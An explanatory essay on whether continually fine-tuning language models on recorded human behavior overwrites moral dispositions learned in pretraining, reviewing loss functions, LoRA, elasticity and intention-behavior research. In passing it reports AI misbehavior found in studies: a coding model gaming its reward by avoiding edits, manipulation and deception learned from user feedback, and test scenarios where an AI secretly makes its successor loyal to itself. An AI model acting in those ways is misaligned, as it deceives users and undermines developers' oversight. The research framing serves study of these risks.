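# Whether continual fine-tuning on human behavior overwrites the moral dispositions a model learned from text

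## The question and the training it concerns

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting how existing text continues. People wrote that text, so along with facts and grammar the model picks up moral dispositions, which are stable tendencies to judge and act in certain ways across many situations. Developers can keep training a finished model on other material, including records of what people click, buy or skip. But people often act against their own views, so a model that keeps learning from their behavior might lose dispositions it learned from their writing.

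Suppose an assistant tells its users to read a privacy notice before agreeing to it, and its developer trains it every night on logs of the day's clicks so that it can predict what each user will do next. Almost nobody in such logs reads the notice. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (Jha, Trevisan and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 0.22% of users clicked on either of the policy links in the consent banners that one company supplies to thousands of websites.

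Most people nevertheless agree with the assistant. A poll of 4,048 US adults in Axios' *Privacy policies are read by an aging few* (2019) found that 87% thought it important to understand a company's privacy policy before signing up, while 56% always or usually accepted the policy without reading it. SurveyMonkey, which ran the poll, reported that 53% of those who called it important still accepted policies unread all or most of the time. Skipping the notice does not prove indifference, and a log of clicks does not record the reasons for them. *How Americans View Data Privacy* (McClain, Faverio and colleagues, 2023) found that 61% of US adults considered privacy policies ineffective at explaining how companies use their data. The layout of the banner also matters. In the data that Jha and colleagues analysed, over 60% of users refused tracking cookies when they could do so with one click,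 and about 90% accepted them when refusing took more clicks.

The question is whether the assistant will still recommend reading the privacy notice after a year of this training. Its forecasts of clicks should improve, which is harmless by itself, since a model can predict that people will skip notices and still advise them not to. The worry is that the advice will change too. The change would be masking if the old advice stopped appearing in ordinary use but a well-chosen prompt could still bring it back. It would be overwriting if neither prompting nor brief retraining could recover the advice. It also matters whether the change stays with privacy notices or spreads to consent and honesty more generally.

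Researchers have already built something close to this assistant. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a person's next action, using about 360,000 actions from a month of phone use by 20 people. They also released a demonstration version that can train continuously in the background or overnight, using each recorded action once and then discarding it. Their experiments measured prediction accuracy, so they provide no direct evidence about moral dispositions. The researchers do raise a version of the worry, noting that someone who habitually procrastinates may not want a model that helps them do it.

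### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A modern language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that expresses the connection's strength. The weights determine what the model produces from a given input. The same weights contribute to answers on many subjects, with no separate set for advice about privacy, for example.

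Training adjusts a model's weights through a very large number of gradient steps. For each step, the training program gives the model an example and expresses the model's error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates how fast the loss would rise or fall as each weight increased. Together, these rates are the gradient. The program then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

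Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. A base model can continue almost any text, so it can produce the words of many different characters. Post-training then turns it into an assistant with a stable character and rules of conduct. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the usual methods: further training on selected conversations, rewards that reflect human feedback, and training against a written specification of how the model should behave.

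Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a smaller or more specific set of data. The nightly training in the privacy case is online fine-tuning, because it goes on while people use the assistant. The original model is the model before the first night of training, and its dispositions are the ones at risk.

Most assistants do not yet work this way. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how developers usually hold the weights fixed during use, collect feedback, train a new version, and test it before releasing it. According to the essay, continual learning at scale had not reached the leading models as of January 2026. It also points out that later updates would change the same weights that encode safety training.

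### What a recorded action costs

A model that learns from action traces, meaning recorded sequences of situations and the actions people took in them, needs a loss that compares its predictions with those actions. The standard choice is

L = −log p(action | situation)

where p(action | situation) is the probability that the model gave to the action the person actually took. Suppose the log shows a user dismissing a privacy notice, and the model had given that a probability of 0.2 and the alternative, opening the policy, a probability of 0.8. The loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.61 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A probability of 0.9 would have cost only 0.11 nats, and certainty would have cost nothing.

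The model computes these two probabilities from two internal scores, one for each action. In this example, the gradient of the loss is −0.8 for the recorded action's score and +0.8 for the other score. If a training step could change the scores directly, raising the first by 0.4 and lowering the second by 0.4, the probability of dismissal would rise from 0.2 to about 0.36 and the loss would fall to about 1.03 nats.

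But training can shift the scores only by changing the weights that produce them, and the model uses those weights for other answers too. Some of the weights behind a prediction about privacy banners may also contribute to the advice the model gives someone about to sign a lease. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the click, so it doesn't penalize changes to the lease advice.

Over many nights, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the log. If users open the policy 0.22% of the time, the best prediction for that action is 0.0022, and the loss is about 6.12 nats when a user does open it. This forecast is correct, but the formula includes only the situation and the action, not whether the person approves of what they did.

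In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used the same loss to fine-tune a language model, which they called Centaur, on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. They computed the loss only on the participants' responses, not on the text of the instructions. On participants held out of training, the average loss per response fell from 0.58 to 0.44 nats, which means the probability the model assigned to a typical human response rose from about 0.56 to about 0.64.

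### How far the model has moved

A falling loss shows that the model has come closer to the people in the log. It does not show how far the model has moved from where it began. For that, researchers commonly use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

For each possible output x, the formula divides its probability under P by its probability under Q and takes the logarithm. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the probability of x under P. The result is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

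In the privacy example, the original model P assigns probability 0.2 to dismissing the notice and 0.8 to opening the policy, while the trained model Q assigns 0.9978 and 0.0022. The divergence from P to Q is about 4.40 nats, but from Q to P it is only about 1.59 nats, because the measure is not symmetric. It is large when the first distribution gives substantial probability to an outcome that the second almost rules out.

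*Retaining by Doing* (2025) explains that imitation training minimises the KL divergence from the target behavior to the model. Where people behave differently from what the original model predicted, reducing this divergence moves the trained model away from the original. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the divergence between the trained and original models, measured only on the new task, predicted how much a model lost on unrelated benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly tested knowledge and skills such as programming, so the result is indirect evidence about moral dispositions.

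A divergence of 4.40 nats on privacy banners may simply reflect a better forecast. A small average divergence over thousands of ordinary questions could also hide a large change in a few morally important answers.

Developers can also limit which weights they train. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the existing weights fixed and trains a small added set. A layer of the model stores its weights in a large table of numbers, a matrix W₀. LoRA replaces W₀ in use with

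W = W₀ + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one. The width they share is the rank, r. For a matrix of 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 64 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 128,000, or 0.2% as many. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) notes that B usually starts at zero, so that the model's outputs are at first exactly those of the original. Binz and colleagues used adapters of rank 8 for Centaur, which added 0.15% to the number of weights.

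The adapter can change the assistant's advice even though W₀ stays fixed, because every output now depends on the sum of W₀ and BA. There is some evidence that LoRA has milder side effects than full fine-tuning. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained models on programming and mathematics and found that LoRA, in its standard settings, learned these subjects less well than full fine-tuning but better preserved performance on other tasks.

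### Imitation, reactions and notes

A system can learn from people by imitating their actions, by optimising for their reactions, or by keeping notes about them outside its weights. Products often combine these methods, and arguments about one do not always apply to the others.

In imitation, the person supplies the correct answer. If a user dismissed a notice, training raises the probability of dismissal. When a developer optimises for reactions, the model acts first and the person responds, perhaps with a thumbs-up or an annoyed reply. Shenfeld and colleagues write the imitation loss as −log p(y | x), where y is an answer from an outside source to the input x. They write the reward-based loss as −A(x, y) log p(y | x), where y is the model's own answer and A(x, y) expresses how well that answer scored relative to other answers to the same input. Training makes the answer more likely when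 A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

The two signals can conflict even when they come from one person. Someone who never reads privacy notices may give a thumbs-up to an assistant that recommends reading them. Imitating that person's behavior would train the model away from giving the advice, while the rating would reinforce it. The reverse can happen if users who do read the notices find the advice tiresome.

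Some companies already train models on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes programming software, turns users' responses to its coding model into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it, as often as every five hours. In one comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But the reward did not penalise the model for code it never wrote, so at one point the model began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits.

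Reactions are a poor guide to quality in other ways. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a study of commercial chat models, reports that users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Its developers decided against optimizing directly for such signals. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) traces manipulative behavior to imperfect feedback, which implies that a different training algorithm would not remove the problem.

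Imitation differs from optimising for reactions in what the score measures, whatever the training algorithm. Shaikh and colleagues trained their phone model by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards, but this was still imitation because the reward measured how closely a prediction matched what the user went on to do.

Their system also stores notes on its earlier observations and reasoning about a user, and retrieves them when they seem relevant. These notes can change an answer. For example, an assistant that retrieves "this user never reads privacy notices" may leave out its usual advice. But the notes don't change the weights, and deleting a note removes its influence. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts this with harmful patterns in the weights, which nobody yet knows how to remove reliably.

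A model's moral dispositions are at risk of being overwritten only when training changes its weights. The central case is training a model to imitate recorded human actions, because the model then learns directly from what people do, even where that differs from what they endorse. Optimising a model for people's reactions is closely related, since it changes the same weights using a different signal.

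### Two routes to a changed disposition

One route is interference with earlier learning. Gradient steps that fit the new records also change weights that this learning depended on, and researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting. Training to predict clicks would then weaken the assistant's advice to read the notice as a side effect, even if nothing in the logs concerned what an assistant should recommend.

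The other route is for fine-tuning to change the model's inference about what kind of agent it is. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a long record of careless clicks could serve as evidence that the Assistant is careless too. Two related findings give this possibility some support. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), fine-tuning on stories about human characters passed their traits to the Assistant. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can lead to broad bad behavior.

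## Moral dispositions learned from text

Training on behavior can only overwrite a moral disposition that the model already has, and it isn't obvious that learning to predict text gives a model any. A model might learn what people consider wrong from sermons, court records and advice columns without becoming disposed to avoid it, just as a person can know that cheating is wrong and still cheat.

### Knowing, stating and acting

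Suppose someone is selling a used car with a failing gearbox. A model has moral knowledge if it can report that most people think the seller should mention the gearbox. It has a tendency to state the view if it usually recommends mentioning the gearbox when asked what the seller ought to do. It has a tendency to act on the view if it usually mentions the gearbox when it writes the advertisement.

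A base model can write that advertisement as a saint or as a swindler, depending on the prompt. Both versions draw on the same knowledge, since a convincing swindler must know what the buyer would object to. Neither reveals a disposition, because the prompt specified the character. A better test would describe the model only as an AI assistant, then check whether its advertisement mentions the gearbox and still does so when the seller offers a bonus for a quick sale. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this default the alignment prior, meaning the range of good and bad behaviors that a base model draws on when a prompt assigns it a particular persona.

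What a model does can differ from what it knows and says. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained base models on invented documents about a charter that sets out how dispatchers of trading ships should share work fairly, whatever the price. This stage, called midtraining, comes between pretraining and post-training and uses more carefully selected text. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 dispatching decisions in which the charter and the lowest price favored the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time.

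The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the decisions with ones in which the cheaper crew won, contrary to the charter. After this, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though its answers in conversation described the charter as accurately as before and favored rules over profit about as often. The setting is fictional and most conditions ran only once, so this is indirect evidence about behavioral data. But the 164 examples were like a log of clicks in that they recorded only choices, with no argument against the charter.

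### What base models know about morality

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested whether base models contain moral judgments that nobody has trained them to give. Its method labels claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" true or false, without correct answers from humans. It starts with a few random labels and keeps revising them to raise a score, which rises when the model can predict each label from all the others and falls when labels contradict one another.

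On 2,024 everyday judgments, the resulting labels matched human verdicts at least 81% of the time for all four models. Asking the base models directly worked less well, and the smallest Llama model did barely better than chance. On a second benchmark, the method raised a Mistral model's accuracy from 67% to 96% on commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant.

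The experiment shows that pretraining alone supplies a lot of moral knowledge, much of which ordinary questioning doesn't reveal. It doesn't establish that the model is disposed to act on that knowledge, since a swindler could also label these claims correctly. The same method can infer an author's gender from a writing sample, and that ability isn't a disposition either.

Alizadeh and colleagues also had the models judge 8,094 statements about the human rights of different groups. The models made fewer errors on statements that poor people should have the right to own property than on statements that they have that right. The benchmark treats rejecting either kind of statement as bias. But a model that rejects the second kind may be describing the world rather than showing bias, because text contains both what people approve of and what happens.

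Base models are also good at predicting what people do. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compares base models from three families with their post-trained versions, using people's choices in psychology experiments. The base models predicted those choices more accurately at every size. Fine-tuning on action traces may therefore push an assistant partly back towards something it learned in pretraining.

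### Pretraining on stories about AI

To find out whether text also shapes what a model tends to do, researchers have to change the text and train again from the beginning. Tice and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion weights. Each model learned from 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The four versions differed only in what they contained about AI:

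- The unfiltered version used the text as it was.
- The filtered version left out most discussion of AI, which removed about 9% of the documents.
- Another version added invented documents about AIs that behave badly, amounting to about 1% of the text.
- The last added a similar amount about AIs that face the same temptations and behave well.

The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The second option is misaligned, meaning it goes against the developers' intentions. The researchers presented each scenario in eight formats, with the options in both orders, because small models often favor whichever option comes first. They based the added documents on 2,671 of the scenarios and kept the other 1,503, which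 came from a textbook, out of the training material.

All four models then went through the same post-training, on about 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The last column shows the results with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, base model | Same, textbook scenarios | Misaligned choices after post-training |
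|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Adding text about well-behaved AIs to a model's training data before post-training cut its misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and the model did equally well on scenarios that the added text didn't cover. Most of the gap remained after post-training, when the rates were 34% without the added text and 9% with it. This is the best evidence that text seen before post-training can give a model a tendency to make certain choices itself, in addition to knowledge of what others would choose.

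The model in the third row, trained with added text about bad conduct, began as the worst of the four but did better than the unfiltered model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behavior may make such behavior easier to suppress in post-training. If so, a model can benefit from reading about bad conduct, provided that later training teaches it not to imitate what it read.

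The added text described the conduct of AI systems, not human morality in general, and its effects were fairly narrow. On a standard personality test, the base models hardly differed in traits such as agreeableness. They differed somewhat in traits such as psychopathy, but post-training removed most of that difference. The models were also tested by having them choose a letter beside a described action, which is closer to stating what an AI would do than to doing it.

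OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested models in situations closer to real conduct. The company trained a model similar to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same documents, then trained it to reason, without any safety training. On the two-option test, the version trained on documents about good AIs still did better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs, though by less than in the original study. The difference mostly disappeared in realistic conversations and disappeared on average in tasks where the model had to act, such as programming problems that it could only pass by cheating. OpenAI added the documents after pretraining, so a tendency built up throughout pretraining might last better.

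Documents can also affect what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models given identical fine-tuning ended up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) applies a similar technique to a moral subject other than AI. But nobody has yet repeated the four-way comparison with ordinary moral writing, for example by adding or removing advice columns and moral philosophy.

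### Does a model spring back to its pretraining?

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuned models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, a tendency the researchers call elasticity. The idea has been influential, and the paper won a Best Paper award at a leading language-technology conference in 2025.

Their argument treats prediction as a form of data compression. A good code gives short labels to likely text, so a continuation with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. One with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits. Training a model to predict several datasets is then equivalent to finding one code that compresses them all. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and the best overall code favors the largest dataset. In the combined data, the probability of a continuation is an average weighted by size:

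p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

D₁ is the pretraining text, D₂ the post-training data and D₃ new fine-tuning data. The vertical bars stand for the size of each dataset, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the continuation in D₁, D₂ and D₃.

Ji and colleagues assume that the pretraining text (D₁) is far larger than the post-training data (D₂), which is far larger than the later fine-tuning data (D₃). They then prove that as D₃ grows, the model's fit to D₂ worsens faster than its fit to D₁, by a factor proportional to |D₁|/|D₂|. If there is 1,000 times as much pretraining text as post-training data, the fit to the post-training data worsens roughly 1,000 times as fast, up to a constant. They compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring (D₂) much further than the stiff one (D₁).

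The proof also assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning usually comes last and uses only the new data, which gives that data more influence than its size suggests. Another assumption, which the researchers call the main theoretical limitation, is that probabilities in every dataset follow the same heavy-tailed pattern.

In the first of two sets of experiments, researchers saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each version on answers from another. Training towards an earlier version produced a lower loss than training towards a later one in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The margins were sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. A model trained towards an earlier version is also returning to a state it has already been in, which might be easier even without any pull from pretraining.

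In the second part, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, which were safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on up to 2,000 bad ones. Models trained on more good examples started out better, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline levelled off after the initial drop. Both effects were stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The film-review results also held when the researchers trained on negative reviews first.

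### Other explanations for the rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, observed similar reversals but explain them without giving pretraining a special role. In the simplest case of their theory, the force pulling a model back is

−s·a + (1 − s)·b

where s is the probability that the model gives a good answer, and a and b measure how concentrated its good and bad answers are on a few wordings. Suppose a and b are equal. With s at 0.9, the force is −0.8a, which pushes the model towards worse answers. With s at 0.1 it is +0.8a, which pushes it towards better ones. The pull is thus away from either extreme, whatever the model learned in pretraining.

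Huang and colleagues also found that a model whose good behavior had faded relearned it faster than it had first learned it. The earlier training must have left something behind, so the fading looks more like masking than overwriting.

In the experiments on AI conduct, Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on a further 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions. The rate of misaligned choices stayed near its post-training level and showed no sign of returning to the base model's. A return would have been hard to see in the model with added text about good conduct, because post-training had barely changed its rate. The model with added text about bad conduct is more informative, because post-training had greatly improved it and the improvement lasted. But programming exercises, unlike a log of selfish choices, contain little that would make a model behave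 worse. Fine-tuning on harmful advice did cause broad misbehavior in all four models.

A small amount of directly relevant text can also change a tendency. In another version of the experiment, Tice and colleagues trained the model on 550 billion tokens of other data and only then added 500 million tokens about AI conduct, less than a thousandth of the total. Documents about good conduct reduced the base model's misaligned choices from 45% to about 1%, while documents about bad conduct raised them to over 73%.

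The charter experiment supports the same conclusion, since 164 decisions had more effect on the model than 190 million tokens of documents. Baines and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, and the result suggests that the model was not merely returning to a preference for profit learned in pretraining. They trained a model on documents in favor of profit, and 164 decisions that followed the charter then cut its profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%.

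The compression argument concerns how well a model fits a whole body of text, so these results are consistent with it. After fine-tuning, a model can predict almost all of its pretraining text as well as before and still make opposite choices in a few thousand scenarios. But the results do show that the size of a dataset is a poor predictor of how fine-tuning will affect any one disposition.

### Small and large bodies of behavioral data

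The compression argument implies that the effect of click data on an assistant depends on how much of it there is relative to the relevant pretraining text. Suppose that in this text, people who give advice about privacy notices recommend reading them 60% of the time, while users in the click log open them 0.22% of the time. Suppose also that the model treats advising and clicking as the same situation. If the log is 1% as large as the relevant text, the weighted average of the two rates is 59.4%. If the two are equally large, it is about 30%.

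A small fine-tune should therefore leave most tendencies from pretraining in place. Those the assistant learned in post-training are at risk first. Fine-tuning on a very large behavioral dataset might not preserve the pretraining tendencies, and daily logs from many users could eventually grow that large. The theorem doesn't cover that case because it assumes the new dataset is small.

Both predictions depend on how much the model treats the log and the advice as the same situation. If it treats them as separate, its advice could stay the same however long the log is. The effect also depends on which records the log contains. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to single training examples and argues that the ones a model predicts worst do the most to undo its post-training. For an assistant that predicts people will read the notice, those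 would be the records of people dismissing it.

### Pretraining's share in a finished assistant

How much of an assistant's good conduct fine-tuning could overwrite depends on where that conduct comes from. Marks and colleagues and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) both trace the assistant to characters the model learned in pretraining. On that view, most of the assistant's traits come from pretraining, though post-training still determines which ones it shows.

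Other results suggest that post-training has a larger effect, at least on stated views. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned a base model on survey answers typical of Republicans, of Democrats, or of a mixture. Of the model's answers that matched one party's majority, 0% to 99% matched the Democrats, depending on the mixture. A second round of the same kind of fine-tuning could produce an even balance whatever the first round had taught. The questions were about opinions, so the experiment doesn't show whether conduct is as easy to reset.

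Even the 6.9-billion-parameter experiments are inconclusive. Tice and colleagues gave their two-option test to OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, two openly documented models of similar size trained without the added documents. With the same system prompt, these models made misaligned choices 8% and 13% of the time, close to the 9% of the model trained on stories about good AIs. Their pretraining and post-training both differed from those of the experimental models, so either could explain the low rates.

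No study has yet measured how much of a finished assistant's moral conduct comes from pretraining and how much from post-training. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks how a model's expressed values change step by step during post-training, but explicitly excludes pretraining. Separating the two would require pretraining models on data that differs only in its human moral writing, giving them identical post-training, and testing what they do as well as what they say.

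## What people do and what they endorse

People's writing is full of opinions about conduct. A novel that describes a theft usually shows what somebody thinks of it. An action trace records conduct without these opinions. How much their absence matters depends on how far people's conduct departs from their views and whether anyone could detect that from the conduct alone.

### What an action trace contains

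Shaikh and colleagues, who trained models on a month of phone use, illustrate their data format with a short record of one morning:

| Time | Action | Attached image |
|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | snoozes alarm | screenshot 1 |
| 07:01 | snoozes alarm | screenshot 2 |
| 07:02 | snoozes alarm | screenshot 3 |

A model could reasonably predict another snooze from this. But the record leaves out most of what someone would need in order to judge the behavior:

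- It gives no reasons. The person may have worked a night shift or may be avoiding an exam.
- It doesn't show whether the person later regretted staying in bed.
- It omits constraints, such as a baby who was awake until five.
- It omits alternatives that the person didn't notice, such as a colleague's offer to take the early meeting.

Even the column of actions involves some guesswork, because a model that reads images wrote the descriptions from screenshots, about one for every 15 seconds of phone use. In a test on recordings of computer use, descriptions produced in much the same way scored 0.60 out of 1 for similarity to human-written ones.

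Online shops have larger records. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected 230,965 actions by 3,526 Amazon customers for *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* Each entry pairs a simplified version of the web page with the customer's action, which was clicking something, typing a search or closing the window. One customer searched for "tee conector" and then for "tee connector". About 86% of the 31,865 shopping sessions ended without a purchase.

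The logs contained no reasons, so Lu and colleagues had a language model invent one for each action. They told the model that closing the window meant the customer had found nothing they wanted. A customer who found the right coat but then remembered that the rent was due would get the same reason. They say the reasons are meant to improve predictions, not to reproduce what customers actually thought.

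For *OPERA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recorded 51 people shopping on Amazon over four weeks, using a browser extension that sometimes asked them to explain what they had just done. The full dataset has 28,904 actions and 604 explanations, or about one explanation for every 48 actions. None of the twelve earlier datasets the researchers list for comparison includes explanations.

To protect privacy, the extension didn't record the checkout page, so a "purchase" in this dataset is a click on a button such as "buy now". Someone who changed their mind at checkout still counts as a buyer. The explanations can't capture later regret, because people gave them while they were still shopping.

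### The gap between intention and behavior

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people's views predict what they do. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) brings together six meta-analyses, each pooling the results of many studies. An attitude here is a person's overall evaluation of doing something, for example that avoiding red meat is good. An intention is a decision to do it. The table shows how strongly each correlates with later behavior, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

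| Measured beforehand | Correlation with later behavior | Same, after accounting for past behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.30 (426 studies) | 0.14 (239 studies) |
| Intention | 0.42 (465 studies) | 0.22 (239 studies) |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, so attitudes account for about 9% of the variation in what people later do, and intentions for about 18%. McDermott (2016) cites an older, higher estimate for intentions of 28%, based on a correlation of 0.53.

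The last column matters most for a model trained on action traces. Once researchers know what people did before, knowing those people's attitudes adds little to the prediction of what they will do next. A model with a long record of someone's past actions could therefore predict the next one fairly well without representing what that person approves of, and leaving this out would barely raise the training loss.

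In one of the meta-analyses that Conner and Norman discuss, people's behavior correlated more strongly with how pleasant they found an activity (0.30) than with how beneficial they thought it was (0.19). If that holds generally, behavioral traces are better evidence of what people enjoy than of what they consider worthwhile.

These correlations don't show that intentions cause behavior. To test that, Webb and Sheeran gathered 47 experiments in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), each of which had randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. According to McDermott, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations on average but changed behavior by only 0.36. If both were normally distributed, a typical treated person would have stronger intentions than about 75% of the untreated group but would outdo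 only about 64% of them in behavior.

Much of this research concerns habits such as exercise and diet, so it is indirect evidence about honesty or fairness. Intentions also differ from endorsed views, since a person can intend to do something they disapprove of. Some of the gap between intentions and behavior must come from imprecise questionnaires, but it is still large enough that we cannot safely infer a person's views from their behavior.

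### The same actions from different values

Economists often treat choices as evidence of what people want, an approach called revealed preference. A small example shows where it can go wrong. Suppose Tom and Priya each read a privacy notice only if the benefit they see in it exceeds the effort. A short notice takes 1 unit of effort and a long one takes 6.

Tom cares little about privacy and values the benefit of reading at 3, while Priya cares a lot and values it at 10. But the benefit comes after the effort, and when Priya is busy she gives later benefits only 30% of their weight. When she decides whether to read, the benefit therefore counts for 0.3 × 10 = 3, the same as for Tom.

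| | Short notice | Long notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tom, at the moment of choice | 3 − 1 = +2, reads it | 3 − 6 = −3, dismisses it |
| Priya, at the moment of choice | 3 − 1 = +2, reads it | 3 − 6 = −3, dismisses it |
| Priya, on reflection | 10 − 1 = +9, should read it | 10 − 6 = +4, should read it |

Tom and Priya have identical traces. Varying the length of the notices wouldn't distinguish them, because both read a notice whenever the effort is below 3. But Tom would endorse his decision to dismiss the long notice, while Priya would not endorse hers.

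Observing a choice made in advance might help. Suppose both must decide today whether to read a long notice next month. For Priya, the effort and the benefit are now both in the future, so she discounts both and gets 0.3 × (10 − 6) = +1.2. She commits to reading it, while Tom still declines. But to conclude that Priya values privacy, an observer must assume that her advance choice reflects her values and that her choice in the moment was a mistake. Someone else could argue that people make unrealistic plans for next month and that what they do on the day is a better guide to their values.

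Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this point. They divide a person into a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behavior. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. If π is a complete list of what the person does in every situation, then an explanation of the person is any pair for which

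p(R) = π

For any behavior π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R, because a planner could ignore R and always produce π. So even perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation does not rule out any values they might hold.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Three absurd explanations are among the simplest: the person values nothing and acts by reflex, the person is perfectly rational and values exactly what they do at each moment, or the person values the opposite and always chooses what they consider the worst option. A short program can construct each of these from π, whereas a realistic account of someone's biases takes longer to write down.

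Any realistic explanation also has a mirror image that is about as simple. The researchers define the reversed planner −p as the one that treats every score as its negative. The two reversals then cancel out:

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The opposite explanation of Priya's behavior is that she wants companies to have her data and consistently acts against that wish. Nobody would believe this, but her behavior doesn't rule it out.

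These results are limited because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any method must add assumptions about which behavior counts as a mistake, but they don't conclude that values are unknowable. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

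Human writing is full of such judgments, like a friend's advice not to shop while upset, so a model pretrained on it has probably learned many of the assumptions that behavior can't supply. If fine-tuning on traces weakened those assumptions, the model would lose some of what it needs to interpret the traces sensibly.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan apply a related idea to online media in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, each user has both impulsive and reflective preferences. The platform's only goal is to make users better off, but it observes only their behavior. If the next item is tempting enough, the user keeps watching, whatever their reflective preferences.

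Suppose a user would, on reflection, prefer to stop after one video, but finds each further video too tempting to resist with probability q. The user then watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average. If the platform learns to raise q from 0.5 to 0.9, the average rises from 2 videos to 10. Someone who treats viewing as a sign of satisfaction would see this as a great improvement, although the user wanted only the first video. Other users might watch ten videos because they like all ten, and their viewing histories would look the same.

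### Models of conduct and models of approval

A model's predictions can also lean towards what people do or towards what they approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. Depending on the game, players bargained over money, negotiated a price, or decided whether to trust a seller's description of a product.

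The researchers gave each model the rules and the history of the game so far, then recorded the probability it assigned to each possible decision. The model whose probabilities correlated better with people's decisions won the comparison. After the researchers excluded pairs that gave unusable or very poor predictions, base models won 213 comparisons and post-trained models won 22.

The result reversed when there was no history. In the opening round of the bargaining game, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32, but from the second round onwards they lost 82 to 4. They also won 57 of 71 comparisons on games that people played only once, and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that post-training rewards the cooperative and fair answers human raters prefer, whereas players in a long game bluff and take revenge.

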